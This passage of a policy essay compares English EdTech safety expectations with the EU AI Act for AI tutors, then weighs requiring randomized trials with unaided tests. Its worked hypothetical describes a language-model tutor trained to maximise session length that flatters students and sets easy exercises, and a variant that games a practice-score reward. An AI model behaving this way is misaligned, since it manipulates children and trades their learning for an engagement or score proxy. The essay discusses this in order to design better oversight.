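The section on cognitive development aims to prevent "cognitive deskilling". By default, a product should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. GPT Base would have failed this standard, while GPT Tutor would have met most of it. Developers should also monitor how their product affects students' development, and publish a plan with their hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals.

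To limit reliance on the tool, products should tell teachers how often students hand over their thinking, for example by pasting in text or pressing a button that reveals the solution. Products should also have time limits that students can't bypass, and should report how long each student uses them, so that teachers can monitor session length rather than the product maximising it.

In the section on manipulation, the department rules out flattery, guilt and pressure to keep up with classmates. It also rules out "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue". Elsewhere, it expects suppliers to back up any claims with "robust and transparent evidence" and to show that the product fulfils its stated purpose.

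The British standards are guidance and don't bind suppliers by themselves. They mostly use phrases such as "we expect" and "should", and they carry no fines of their own. However, they refer to laws that do bind suppliers, such as the Equality Act and data protection law. A school could also write the standards into a contract or refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet them.

In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new sections. Developers may also be unsure what the standards mean in practice. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to submit imagined examples for an online guide the university is developing with the department.

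### One tutor under both sets of rules

Suppose a school requires its 12-year-olds to use a maths tutor built on a language model. The tutor is unbiased, but its developer trained it to maximise session length, and it has learned to chat, praise students and set exercises they can already do. After a term, students of every kind have learned less than they would have from a textbook. Teachers don't use the tutor's reports for grades.

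| Rule | What it would require of this tutor | Would it catch the wrong objective? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, data and bias (Article 10) | Nothing, unless its reports counted towards grades; then representative data, a check for bias and stated assumptions | Probably not |
| EU, risk management (Article 9) | Nothing, unless its reports counted towards grades; then control of foreseeable risks and tests suited to its purpose | Possibly |
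| EU, prohibited practices (Article 5) | No manipulation or exploitation that is likely to cause significant harm | Only in an extreme case |
| England, cognitive development | Hints before answers, and a published plan with outcome measures | Only if the measures include unaided knowledge |
| England, time on the product | Time limits, and no attempts to extend sessions artificially | Yes |
| England, manipulation | No flattery and no design that prolongs use | Yes |
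| England, evidence | Evidence for its claims and stated purpose | Depends on the purpose |

If the tutor's reports did count towards grades, the most important question under EU law would be whether teaching very little is a risk to fundamental rights. The Commission warns on its education page that badly designed systems may violate the right to education. A regulator could argue that a compulsory tutor violates this right if it wastes a term. The developer could reply that the students still had a school, a teacher and a course.

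The testing requirement depends on how the developer describes the product, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A developer who promises to improve students' maths needs some measure of maths, but could choose correct answers during practice. A developer who promises only to keep students practising could argue that session length is the appropriate measure.

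The English requirement for evidence has the same weakness. One of the department's categories of educational use is "learner engagement and interaction", so a supplier could state a purpose that doesn't require much learning. Even if the stated purpose is to teach fractions, the standards don't specify a comparison group, a delay before testing or a test without the tutor.

A developer who followed the English rules on prolonging use would have to abandon this tutor's objective, but could then reward a new tutor for students' correct answers in practice exercises. That tutor could follow all the rules by starting with hints, avoiding flattery and ending every session on time. It would still teach little if it set exercises that students already knew how to do. Giving hints before answers wasn't enough for GPT Tutor to improve exam scores.

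### Whether to require proof of learning

A stricter rule would require developers to randomly assign students to the tutor or to ordinary teaching, then test all of them some weeks later without the tutor's help.

The best argument for testing students without the tutor is that practice scores, students' own judgements and comparisons between groups can all miss the harm a tutor does, so the people who could object may not notice it. Students also can't stop using the tutor if the school makes it compulsory. Rules about the tutor's behaviour help, but regulators have to anticipate each bad tactic, and a system trained to maximise a reward may find ones they missed. An unaided test can reveal lost learning whatever tactic caused it.

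The first argument against requiring trials is their cost. If a tutor does no harm, a trial would need about 1,240 students in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Schools often have to assign whole classes, which makes trials larger. With 25 students per class and 10% of the variation in scores lying between classes, the trial would need about 4,200 students per group, or nearly 340 classes in total. Adjusting for earlier grades would reduce these numbers, but a small developer might still be unable to pay, which could leave the market to the largest companies.

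Trials are also slow. The Turkish experiment took place in autumn 2023, but the journal article appeared in 2025, by which time newer models had replaced GPT-4. If every update needed a new trial, students would have to wait for improvements that might help them.

People also disagree about what a tutor should achieve. Some want students to remember methods, while others care more about curiosity, confidence or the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A single official test would favour some of these goals, and developers would train their tutors to raise scores on it, just as the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example teaches to the test.

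These objections are strong against requiring a trial before every release, but weaker against checking widely used products every few years. Developers could choose which knowledge or skill to test, as long as students had to show it without the tutor and an outside body wrote the questions. England could add such a test to the plan it already expects developers to publish, with results for each group of students as well as the average.

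Smaller products could have smaller trials, which would miss slight losses but could still find serious ones. The Turkish experiment, with fewer than 1,000 students, was large enough to detect the harm from GPT Base.
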